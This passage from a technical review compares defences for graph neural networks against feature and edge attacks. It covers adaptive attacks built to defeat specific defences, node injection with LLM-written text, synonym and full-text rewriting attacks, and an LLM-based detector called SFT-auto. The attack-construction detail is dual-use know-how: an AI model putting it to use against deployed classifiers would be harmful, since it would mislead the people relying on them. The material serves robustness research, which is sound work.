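Abbahaddou and colleagues also applied RobustCRF to other defended networks. Under PGD on the citation networks, it changed the accuracy of RGCN, GCORN and NoisyGNN by between −0.04 and +0.35 points. Under noise, the largest gain was for NoisyGNN on Cora, from 78.6% to 81.1%. NoisyGNN with RobustCRF had exactly the same average accuracy on clean data, 81.07%, which would mean that the noise did not reduce its accuracy. Every other network in the experiment lost accuracy to noise on Cora, so this figure needs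 checking before anyone relies on it.

The uncertainty is far greater on Texas. The standard deviation of the GCN's accuracy is 18.5 points on clean data and 19.2 under PGD. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 37 nodes, each worth 2.7 points, so a typical run differed from the average by about seven nodes. RobustCRF's 9.7-point lead in clean accuracy has an uncertainty of about 6 points. Its smaller standard deviation of 5.0 points may be more interesting than the lead, but ten runs on 37 nodes cannot establish much about a defence.

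Even the precise comparisons account only for variation between training runs. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, every run used the same training and test papers, so a network could score highest on those papers without being more robust in general.

### Where robust aggregation was tested

Neither main table includes the Soft Medoid, the Soft Median or RUNG, although Geisler and colleagues had published the first two well before either study. They compared the Soft Medoid with RGCN, but in an experiment that applied the same changed edges to every network.

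The closest results are in an appendix to the GCORN study, which tests ElasticGNN, one of the networks with an unsquared penalty on differences between neighbours:

| Attack | Network | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.5 | GCN | 68.4% | 57.8% | 68.3% |
| | ElasticGNN | 72.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% |
| Noise, 1.0 | GCN | 41.7% | 38.2% | 60.1% |
| | ElasticGNN | 54.4% | 43.8% | 56.8% |
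| PGD | GCN | 54.1% | 52.3% | 66.1% |
| | ElasticGNN | 64.7% | 50.8% | 64.6% |

ElasticGNN is clearly more robust than the GCN on Cora, but slightly less robust under PGD on CiteSeer and PubMed. GCORN is more robust than ElasticGNN in every case. ElasticGNN's mixed results are roughly what the theory would predict, because robust averaging relies on a clean majority and these attacks corrupt all nodes at once.

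*Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-GNN, which gives less weight to neighbours with high estimated uncertainty, and compares it with several other networks on Cora. Under a PGD attack on the features with a budget of 0.05, the GCN scored 72.3%, GAT 73.2%, GNNGuard 76.2%, RUNG 77.0% and UnGSL, which reduces the weight of low-confidence neighbours, 77.3%. RUNG's gain of 4.7 points over the GCN is encouraging for robust aggregation. But GNNGuard, RUNG and UnGSL are quite different defences and scored within 1.1 points of each other, on one dataset and at one budget, so the result is weak evidence of which is best.

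GNNGuard's gain here also contrasts with its poor results when noise is combined with changed edges. A small budget may explain the difference, because it would leave most neighbours similar enough for GNNGuard to keep their edges.

Including these results, four studies have attacked the features of an undefended GCN on Cora with PGD. Its accuracy under attack was 54.1% in the GCORN study, 59.6% in Mafi and colleagues' experiment, 72.3% in Choi and colleagues' and 76.4% in the RobustCRF study. Its clean accuracy was between 79.2% and 82.6% in all four. The details of the attack changed the result by 22 points, which is more than the largest improvement over the GCN by any defence in these tables under PGD on Cora.

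For a fair test, adding the Soft Median to such a comparison would also require a GCN baseline that uses the same diffused graph. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes a version of the Soft Median that includes graph diffusion, and Geisler and colleagues found that the Soft Median loses much of its robustness to changed edges without this step. The links that diffusion adds also help to average out feature noise, whatever type of average is used.

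## Harder tests: attacks aimed at the defence and attacks on the underlying text

Most of the experiments so far used random noise or perturbations designed for an undefended GCN. An adaptive attacker looks for perturbations that work against the defence itself. Such attacks have overturned many claims about structural defences, but almost nobody has tried them on defences against feature attacks.

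### Rebuilding the attack for each defence

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* surveyed 49 defences and found that virtually none of the papers proposing them had tested an adaptive attack. It selected seven defences before running any experiments, usually the most cited of each kind. Four were GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard, RGCN and the Soft Median with graph diffusion. The other three were SVD-GCN, which simplifies the graph's adjacency matrix, ProGNN, which learns a cleaner graph during training, and GRAND, which trains on randomly thinned features. All the attacks changed edges, so the results don't directly measure robustness to corrupted features.

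The usual test computes changes on a GCN and applies them to the defended network. The study instead computed them on the defended network, after dealing with whatever hindered the search:

- For GCN-Jaccard, the attack considered only edges that the filter would keep. A first version took about half an hour to build.
- For GNNGuard, it let gradients pass through edges that the similarity cut-off removes.
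- For the Soft Median, it calculated distances to all nodes, so that every possible new edge had a gradient.
- For SVD-GCN, it replaced an unstable matrix decomposition with an approximation that has useful gradients. This took about three days.
- For RGCN, an ordinary gradient attack was enough.

These changes applied only during the search. The final accuracy came from the intact defence.

The study measured robustness to whole-graph attacks as the area between a network's accuracy curve and that of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only each node's own features. The area covers attack budgets from zero to the point where the curves cross. Adaptive attacks reduced this area, and a similar measure for attacks on single nodes, by 40% on average compared with transferred attacks.

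The 40% is measured against the study's own transferred attacks, which were stronger than those in most papers, so the original papers may have overstated robustness by even more. SVD-GCN did worst, with its accuracy on Cora-ML falling to 24% and 9% in the two whole-graph settings when at most 5% of the edges were changed. GRAND and the Soft Median kept an advantage over the GCN in some settings, but a smaller one than their papers had reported.

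### Which structural defences survived

Hou and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on several of the same defences and added TWIRLS and ElasticGNN to the comparison. In this first comparison, only the Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN clearly beat an undefended GCN, and all three fell below the MLP at large budgets. ElasticGNN's result is less certain because they did not know how to attack it adaptively and used transferred perturbations instead.

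Their main experiments also included RUNG, which removes edges between very different nodes. The table compares accuracy on Cora-ML under the transferred attacks described earlier with accuracy under adaptive ones:

| Network | 10% of edges, transferred | 10%, adaptive | 40% of edges, transferred | 40%, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.6% | 69.6% | 49.8% | 48.4% |
| Soft Median | 79.0% | 75.5% | 60.4% | 58.1% |
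| TWIRLS | 79.7% | 72.9% | 72.8% | 58.7% |
| RUNG | 82.9% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 65.1% |
| MLP | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |

The GCN's results hardly change, because the transferred attack was already designed for a GCN. RUNG remains the best network, but at 40% its lead over the GCN shrinks from 28 points to 17, and its lead over the MLP disappears.

The networks differ more in accuracy under attacks on single nodes. When the attacker could change as many edges as the target had neighbours, the GCN labelled 2.7% of targets correctly, RGCN 6.0%, GNNGuard 14.0%, TWIRLS 36.0%, the Soft Median 46.7% and RUNG 70.7%. The MLP scored 72.6%. Some defences missing from the first comparison, including NoisyGNN with 36.1%, did about as well as TWIRLS.

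RUNG's edge weights are exactly zero beyond its threshold, so a gradient attack could miss useful changes. Hou and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing RUNG against perturbations computed on the other networks. These all did less damage to RUNG than the adaptive attack did.

### Did feature attacks know the defence?

The main evaluations of defences against feature attacks were mostly not adaptive:

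| Defence | Feature attacks in its own evaluation | Knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| AirGNN | Random noise, Nettack | None |
| GCORN | Random noise, PGD, Nettack | None for noise and Nettack, unclear for PGD |
| RobustCRF | Random noise, PGD | No attack designed for its sampling step |
| SepAT | Closed-form attack | The trained weights, but only the perturbation used in training |

Nettack's choice of words took no account of AirGNN's adaptive scores.

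GCORN would be easy to attack adaptively because its orthonormal weights are fixed after training, so PGD on the trained network would need no special adjustment. Abbahaddou and colleagues describe their PGD attack too briefly to confirm that they ran it this way. On ogbn-arxiv, PGD left AirGNN with 55.7% accuracy but hardly affected the GCN, which suggests that they may have used each network's own gradients. But *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* warns that papers on structural defences that mention PGD without details have almost always attacked a GCN and transferred the resulting perturbations to the defence.

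An attack designed against the network that RobustCRF starts from does not account for RobustCRF's averaging over nearby inputs. An adaptive test would, but it is less urgent here because RobustCRF barely improved on the GCN even under the attacks in its own study.

For SepAT, as for GCORN, PGD on the trained network would be an adaptive test.

The certificates discussed earlier need no adaptive test, because they cover every attack within their budget.

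### What an adaptive feature attack needs

When features change, a defence that reweights neighbours changes both the vectors it averages and their weights. An attack needs gradients for both. GNNGuard's published code excludes the similarity calculation from gradients during training. A feature attack that kept this exclusion would account for a word's effect on the classifier but not on the edges, so it could miss the attack described earlier, in which deleting three shared words disconnects a target from its neighbours. One remedy is to replace the similarity cut-off with a smooth function during the search and restore the cut-off for the test.

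AirGNN has gradients almost everywhere, but they can be tiny. If a node's input z is at a distance r from its neighbourhood average y, and r is greater than γλ, the update is

x = y + γλ(z − y)/r.

Moving z further out along the same line has no effect, and moving it sideways by a small distance s changes x by γλs/r. With γλ = 0.5 and r = 250, about the deviation of a noisy Cora node, that change is 0.002s. PGD that starts from large random noise would therefore get very little gradient for that node's features. It should start close to the clean features, where sideways moves change x more, and also try changing the neighbours, whose influence AirGNN does not limit.

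For defences that use random noise, such as NoisyGNN, a gradient from a single run may reflect the noise more than the features. Averaging gradients over 25 runs cuts this random error to a fifth. The final accuracy should be measured with new noise, so that fitting the attack to particular random numbers does not make it look stronger.

Averaging can require a lot of computation. PGD with 40 steps and five starting points needs 200 gradients for an undefended network. RobustCRF runs the network 31 times for each prediction, so the same attack would take 62,000 runs if it averaged over ten predictions.

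An attack needs several starting points because its search can get stuck. For each budget, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* kept the strongest result from all its attacks, including those with smaller budgets and those transferred from other defences. Applying the same rule would have exposed a problem in the RobustCRF study, where four of five networks were more accurate on Texas after PGD than before. A proper search for the worst case can never raise accuracy, because the unchanged features are within every budget.

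An attack's strength also depends on the loss the attacker maximises. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability p. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a node with p = 0.01, already misclassified, but only 0.4 for a node with p = 0.6. An attack on the whole graph that maximises cross-entropy would therefore use much of its budget on nodes that are already wrong.

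Instead, the study often used the hyperbolic tangent of the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. With two classes, the corresponding gradients are 0.0004 and 0.85, so the attack concentrates on nodes whose labels it can still change.

### Why the MLP is no longer a safe baseline

A structural attack cannot affect an MLP, because the MLP does not use edges. If a defence is less accurate than the MLP, discarding the graph would therefore have worked better.

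An MLP does not use information from neighbouring nodes, so clean neighbours cannot compensate when an attack corrupts a node's features. In Liu and colleagues' Nettack experiment, an MLP was the most vulnerable model tested.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* proposes label propagation as the baseline for feature attacks. It must use the same training labels as the defence. The 68.0% on Cora comes from 20 labels per topic, so a study that trains on 60% of the nodes would need its own figure. Neither baseline is safe if the attacker can change both features and edges.

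The study also ran preliminary feature attacks on SVD-GCN, which simplifies the feature matrix as well as the graph. SVD-GCN was not considerably more robust than a GCN, even though these attacks were not adaptive.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

In a node injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes, chooses their features freely, and links them to genuine nodes, which then take in the false features through aggregation. The attacker does not need access to the features of existing nodes. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sets common rules for such attacks and ranks attacks and defences on public leaderboards.

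The attacker knows the graph, its features and the training labels, but not the test labels or the defence. The attacker can query the network a limited number of times. The rules limit how many new nodes can be added and how many edges each can have, and every feature must lie within the range found in the original data. The defender trains on clean data that does not include the test nodes.

Keeping the test nodes out of training answers Zügner and colleagues' objection that evasion is unrealistic when the network has already seen the nodes it must label. It also prevents a trivial defence in which a defender that has seen all the genuine nodes memorises them and ignores any new ones.

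The benchmark has five datasets with between 2,680 and 659,574 nodes. It also tests attacks that modify the existing graph, but these can change only edges, so the benchmark never tests a node whose own features are false. An MLP that classifies existing nodes is therefore a safe baseline again, because it ignores the injected nodes.

On the largest dataset, a citation network called grb-aminer, the strongest attack was TDGIA. These are some of the results, with the last two columns covering only test nodes with few links:

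| Network | All nodes, clean | All nodes, TDGIA | Few links, clean | Few links, TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT with adversarial training | 67.9% | 67.7% | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| RGCN with adversarial training | 65.8% | 63.6% | 58.1% | 56.8% |
| RGCN | 65.9% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 56.1% |
| GCN with layer normalisation | 66.2% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| GAT | 68.0% | 56.6% | 59.9% | 42.4% |

GAT with adversarial training ranked first and lost almost no accuracy, although GAT's attention alone is not a defence. The training exposed the network to attacks such as injected nodes. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each node's vector to a standard mean and spread, also helped on all five datasets. It limits how much a node can influence others by having an unusually large vector.

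The leaderboard ranks defences by a weighted average over attacks. With five attacks and a clean test, the strongest attack on a network counts for two-thirds of the score. This is much better than a plain average, which weak attacks could inflate.

But the attackers do not know the defence and compute perturbations on a substitute network, so the leading result shows resistance to transferred attacks that resemble those used in training. Zheng and colleagues also found that rankings differed between datasets, and they could not run GNNGuard on the larger graphs because their version needs a full matrix of node pairs.

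### Who can change features?

An author choosing the words of a paper or a seller rewriting a product description can change their own node but usually not their neighbours' nodes. A direct attack with a limited number of flips is a reasonable model of this. Node injection is a better model of an attacker who creates several false accounts or publishes several papers.

The whole-graph attacks studied by Abbahaddou, Mafi and their colleagues change every node at once, so an attacker would need access to the database or to the software that converts documents into features. Zheng and colleagues likewise consider modifying existing nodes possible in theory but difficult in practice. Whole-graph attacks are still useful for finding weaknesses, and the same mathematics could describe a faulty sensor or a software error that affects all nodes alike.

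Even an attacker with full control over a document cannot produce every feature vector. They can probably fit five extra words into an abstract, but they cannot make a word 0.005 present, which is the kind of change that whole-graph PGD makes.

When features are averages of word vectors, as on ogbn-arxiv, replacing one word in a 150-word text moves the average by 1/150 of the difference between the old and new words' vectors. The attacker can replace many words, but the average can move only in ways that real words' vectors allow, and the edited text should still read like a paper.

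The benchmark's limit on the range of each feature does not solve this, because it would allow an injected node with every feature at its highest observed value, even if no real document comes close to that combination.

### Injecting text instead of vectors

Lei, Hu, Ren and Wei addressed this problem in *Intruding with Words* (2024) by studying injection attacks in which the attacker has to write actual text. Their best-known attack, WTGIA, first chooses words that would mislead a GCN and then has a large language model (LLM) write a text around them. They found that the need for readable text affects an attack's strength, and that defenders could weaken WTGIA by changing how they convert text into features.

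Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, tested WTGIA on many more defences. They compared binary word features with features from RoBERTa, a neural network that converts text into a vector. These are the accuracies on Cora at the larger of two budgets, which works out at about 120 new papers with 17 links each:

| Network | Clean, word features | WTGIA, word features | WTGIA, RoBERTa |
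|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.0% | 47.9% | 85.0% |
| GCORN | 83.3% | 32.1% | 81.0% |
| NoisyGNN | 86.4% | 52.5% | 83.8% |
| GNNGuard | 82.3% | 61.3% | 83.8% |
| RGCN | 86.2% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Soft Median with diffusion | 80.6% | 79.0% | 84.0% |
| RUNG | 81.7% | 79.8% | 84.2% |

With word features, the Soft Median and RUNG lost less than 2 points, while the GCN lost 38. If all the false links went to the 542 test papers, each paper would gain nearly four false links, about as many as it has genuine neighbours. But a GCN gives an injected paper with 18 links, including its self-link, only about half the weight of a paper with five, so the corrupted inputs would usually remain a minority by weight. Robust aggregation is designed for that situation.

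GCORN did worst, even though it had done best in the comparison of feature defences by Abbahaddou and colleagues. Its bound assumes a fixed graph and so does not cover new nodes, but that does not explain why it was less accurate than the undefended GCN. Lei and colleagues describe GCORN as using polynomial filters, which the original method does not have, so their implementation may differ from the original.

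The attacker chose words to target a network with word features, and every network in the table lost less accuracy when it used RoBERTa instead. The GCN lost 2.8 points rather than 38, and GCORN lost 6.5 rather than 51. These results are little evidence of how the networks would perform against an attacker who knows that the defender uses RoBERTa.

### Synonyms and text encoders

Lei and colleagues also tested TextFooler, which replaces individual words while trying to preserve a text's meaning. They chose the replacements to mislead a GCN whose features came from MiniLM, another text encoder, with a perturbation rate of 40%. The defenders then used either the same encoder or a different kind of feature. On Cora the accuracies were:

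| Network | Clean, MiniLM | Attacked, MiniLM | Attacked, word features | Attacked, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4% | 57.3% | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| NoisyGNN | 85.9% | 59.4% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| RGCN | 88.0% | 76.3% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| APPNP | 84.9% | 53.8% | 85.7% | 79.4% |
| GNNGuard | 82.8% | 49.6% | 80.4% | 71.4% |

The attack lowered the GCN's score by 29 points when the attacker's encoder matched the defender's, and by less than 1 point when it did not. The attacker's knowledge of the encoder mattered more than any defence in the table. Keeping the encoder secret therefore helps in practice, but it is a weak basis for claiming robustness, since an attacker may guess the encoder or try several.

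RGCN did much better than the GCN when the encoder matched. This is RGCN's best result under a realistic feature attack, but the attacker had chosen the words to mislead a GCN. GNNGuard was less accurate than the GCN with all three kinds of features. Its similarity weights can isolate a node whose own text has changed, as expected from the earlier arithmetic.

### Rewriting whole texts

Because synonym attacks transferred poorly, Lei and colleagues instead based their main text attack on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which they used to rewrite the texts of 40% of the test nodes. They prompted the model to write text of similar length that did not fit the node's topic or, where possible, any of its neighbours' topics.

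This is a severe test of how much a network relies on a node's own text, but it is less clearly a test of errors. The attack replaces the text instead of subtly changing it. If someone replaces a paper on databases with one on robotics, "databases" may no longer be the correct label, but the experiment still counts it as correct.

The study covered ten datasets, including citation networks, web pages, social networks and online shops. It compared GNNs with methods that use LLMs directly. One of these, SFT-neighbor, fine-tunes the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B to classify a node from its text and the texts of up to six neighbours. The table gives accuracies on CiteSeer, where the GNNs used word features:

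| Method | Clean | 20% of edges changed | 40% of test texts rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.9% | 54.9% | 60.7% |
| RGCN | 73.8% | 58.3% | 63.8% |
| GCORN | 73.4% | 58.5% | 54.5% |
| APPNP | 71.9% | 64.4% | 38.4% |
| SFT-neighbor | 76.2% | 71.5% | 43.8% |

APPNP and SFT-neighbor were the most robust to changed edges and the least robust to changed text. Both rely heavily on a node's own content, APPNP through its residual connection. If SFT-neighbor had mislabelled every rewritten paper and labelled the other 60% as accurately as before, it would have scored 0.6 × 76.2% = 45.7%, slightly above its actual score. By the same calculation, the GCN still labelled about 41% of the rewritten papers correctly, because their neighbours' texts were mostly genuine.

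GCORN lost more accuracy than the GCN here and on Cora, where it lost 6.0 points and the GCN lost 3.3. Orthonormal weights limit the effect of small changes, so there is no strong reason to expect them to help when an attacker replaces the whole text.

Lei and colleagues describe this pattern as a trade-off between robustness to changes in text and robustness to changes in structure. GNNGuard and RUNG were also strong against changed edges and much weaker against rewritten text. This agrees with the theory, since both can cut a target node off from neighbours that differ from it. RGCN was an exception on CiteSeer, where it did slightly better than the GCN in both tests. The edge attack was also designed for a GCN, which may exaggerate the GCN's weakness to changed edges.

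The effect of changed edges also depends on the dataset. SFT-neighbor lost only 0.4 points on PubMed, where the text alone is very informative, but the text-based methods were more vulnerable to false edges on product networks, where neighbours contribute more.

Poisoning changed the ranking again. When 80% of the training texts were rewritten, most GNNs lost 5% to 10% of their accuracy on CiteSeer, while SFT-neighbor, a fine-tuned LLM, lost 25%. An LLM fine-tuned on false examples learns the wrong relation between text and label, whereas a GNN can still use the genuine texts of neighbouring nodes.

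### SFT-auto: deciding which information to trust

Lei and colleagues first tried training their LLM-based methods with noise. Adding false neighbours to the training data improved robustness to changed edges, and adding false texts improved robustness to changed text. Adding both did not protect against both attacks.

Their proposed defence, SFT-auto, first tries to detect what has been corrupted. It fine-tunes an LLM on three kinds of examples: ordinary nodes, nodes whose text comes from a different class and carries the label "text_attacked", and nodes whose own text is missing. At test time it proceeds as follows:

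1. The LLM predicts a topic or the extra label "text_attacked".
2. If it predicts an attack on the text, it classifies the node again from its neighbours alone.
3. If the text seems genuine but at least half the neighbours are dissimilar to the node, it removes the dissimilar neighbours and classifies the node from its text and the rest.
4. Otherwise it uses the node's text and its neighbours, leaving out any neighbours whose text it has flagged.

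This avoids GNNGuard's main failure, because a target with false text can still use its neighbours. SFT-auto was more consistent across the two kinds of attack than the other methods. A version that replaced the LLM with a GCN was far worse at detecting false text. SFT-auto requires only modest extra computation, with at most 1.3 times as many training examples and a second prediction only for flagged nodes.

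However, the detector's task was unusually close to the test attack. It learned to flag text from the wrong class, and its prompt included disagreement with most neighbours as a sign of an attack, while the attack used a prompt for text that disagreed with the neighbours. An attacker who knew about SFT-auto could instead write text on a topic that some of the neighbours share, or change just enough to move a borderline paper into another class. The study's adaptive attacks changed edges, and they targeted GNNGuard's similarity threshold and the choice of text encoder rather than SFT-auto's detector.
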